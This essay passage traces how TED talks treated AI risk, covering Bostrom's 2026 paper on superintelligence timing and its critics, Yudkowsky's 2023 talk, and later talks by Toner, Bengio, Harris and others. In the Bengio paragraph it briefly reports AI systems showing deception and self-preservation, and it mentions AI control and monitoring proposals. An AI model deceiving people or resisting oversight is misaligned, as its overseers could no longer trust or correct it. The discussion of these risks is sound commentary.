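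For many of the cases he considers, Bostrom recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it. Häggström, the mathematician who criticised Amodei's waiting period, calls this accelerationism and finds it abhorrent. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly in favour of rushing.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said that the paper does not give his whole view. He had deliberately considered only the interests of people who already exist, a standpoint he would not endorse all things considered. Several of his best-known earlier papers had counted everyone who might ever live, which makes extinction vastly worse than a delay. One critic replied that the choice of standpoint decides the answer in advance. People alive today also care whether their children live and whether humanity continues,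 and a count of their own remaining years leaves this out. Another critic pointed out that a badly aligned AI, or a well-aligned one controlled by a few powerful people, might do something worse than kill everyone. A third asked why the main analysis left out the chance that ordinary medicine would cure ageing first. Bostrom agreed that such progress would be a reason to wait longer for superintelligence.

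The critics are right that the headline comparison in Bostrom's 2026 paper sounds more general than its assumptions allow. But the paper is not a retraction of his TED talk. In 2015 he told the audience to solve the control problem in advance and did not ask anyone to delay AI, whereas in the paper he recommends a short pause in many cases. The paper also reveals little about how dangerous he thinks superintelligence is, since its argument is meant to work for a wide range of risks. Although he softened his tone more than his estimate of the danger, a TED audience that heard him compare superintelligence to surgery would have left with a very different impression from the one Yudkowsky gave.

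### How TED chose

TED gave the subject much more attention in 2023. Marcus called it the first year in which AI was a central focus of the conference, which fits Tegmark's complaint in 2018 that TED was too fixated on AI's short-term problems to discuss the long term. Anderson explained the change on stage by comparing the arrival of AI to that of the internet and calling it "the most important conversation we will be having", according to MediaPost. He did not want to leave that conversation to technologists, politicians or artists alone.

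This explains why there were so many talks on AI, but not why one speaker predicted that everyone would die. The session had no such talk until TED added Yudkowsky at the last moment. He read his talk from his phone, according to VC Cafe (2023), an attendee's account. Going by the programme that Cool Hunting describes, the session's other speakers were Brockman, Choi, Marcus, Wang and Sal Khan, who demonstrated an AI tutor. Without Yudkowsky, they would have discussed unreliable chatbots, war and education, and the possibility of catastrophe would have come up mainly in the host's questions to Brockman.

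TED also gave Yudkowsky relatively little time. His video is about five and a half minutes shorter than Choi's, which TED lists at 16 minutes 2 seconds.

The pause letter and the Time article had appeared only weeks before the conference and probably brought Yudkowsky to TED's attention, although Anderson mentioned only the wish for a more urgent voice. Yudkowsky had held his opinion for years, so if that is what happened, the release of ChatGPT changed the programme by making him seem topical.

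The AI conference that October had a similar origin, since Topol attributes it to the intense interest in the subject. It is also a useful test because it put speakers with different outlooks on one stage. Ars Technica reports that many of them expected human-level AI very soon, but that the speakers reached no solid consensus on whether it would be beneficial or dangerous.

This is what one would expect if progress in AI explained the shorter timelines and the choice of speakers explained much of the alarm. Sutskever expected machines as powerful as the ones Yudkowsky feared, but was hopeful about them. In 2023 almost any TED speaker who built AI was likely to say that AGI was close, while the claim that humanity would certainly die came from Yudkowsky.

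### TED after 2023

TED continued to give AI as much attention, but it did not settle on Yudkowsky's tone. Before the 2024 conference, Marcus was looking forward to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, Rumman Chowdhury, who tests AI systems for bias and other faults, and the roboticist Daniela Rus. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who by then ran Microsoft's consumer AI business, suggested thinking of AI as something like a new digital species. He meant this partly as a warning, but he was also describing products he wanted to build.

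Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board when it briefly dismissed Sam Altman, also spoke in 2024. She agreed with Yudkowsky that nobody fully understands how AI systems work, but drew a milder conclusion. She argued that governments do not need to understand a system completely before they require its makers to disclose what they are building, admit outside auditors and report accidents. Marcus had asked for similar checks in 2023, and O'Neil had asked for audits in 2017.

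In 2025 Yoshua Bengio's talk was the closest in subject to Yudkowsky's. He warned that companies were making AI systems more autonomous while the systems were showing signs of deception and self-preservation. But like Russell and Tegmark, he had a technical proposal. He wanted to build an AI that would explain and predict without having goals of its own, and use it to block dangerous actions by other systems. At the same conference Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, warned of chaos if everyone had powerful AI without restraint, and of tyranny if a few companies and governments kept it to themselves. He called for a narrow path between the two, on which power would come with responsibility.

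Anderson also interviewed Altman there, and again asked the head of a leading AI company about the danger of what it was making. But Bhargava, in *3 Powerful Talks from TED This Week That Are Already Available*, thought the most shared talk was perhaps the one by the journalist Carole Cadwalladr, who accused technology companies of dismantling democracy. She urged people to protect their data and resist surveillance. Her talk was about the power of the people who own the machines. Tegmark had worried about this in 2015, when he said there were some people he would not want in charge of a superhuman AI.
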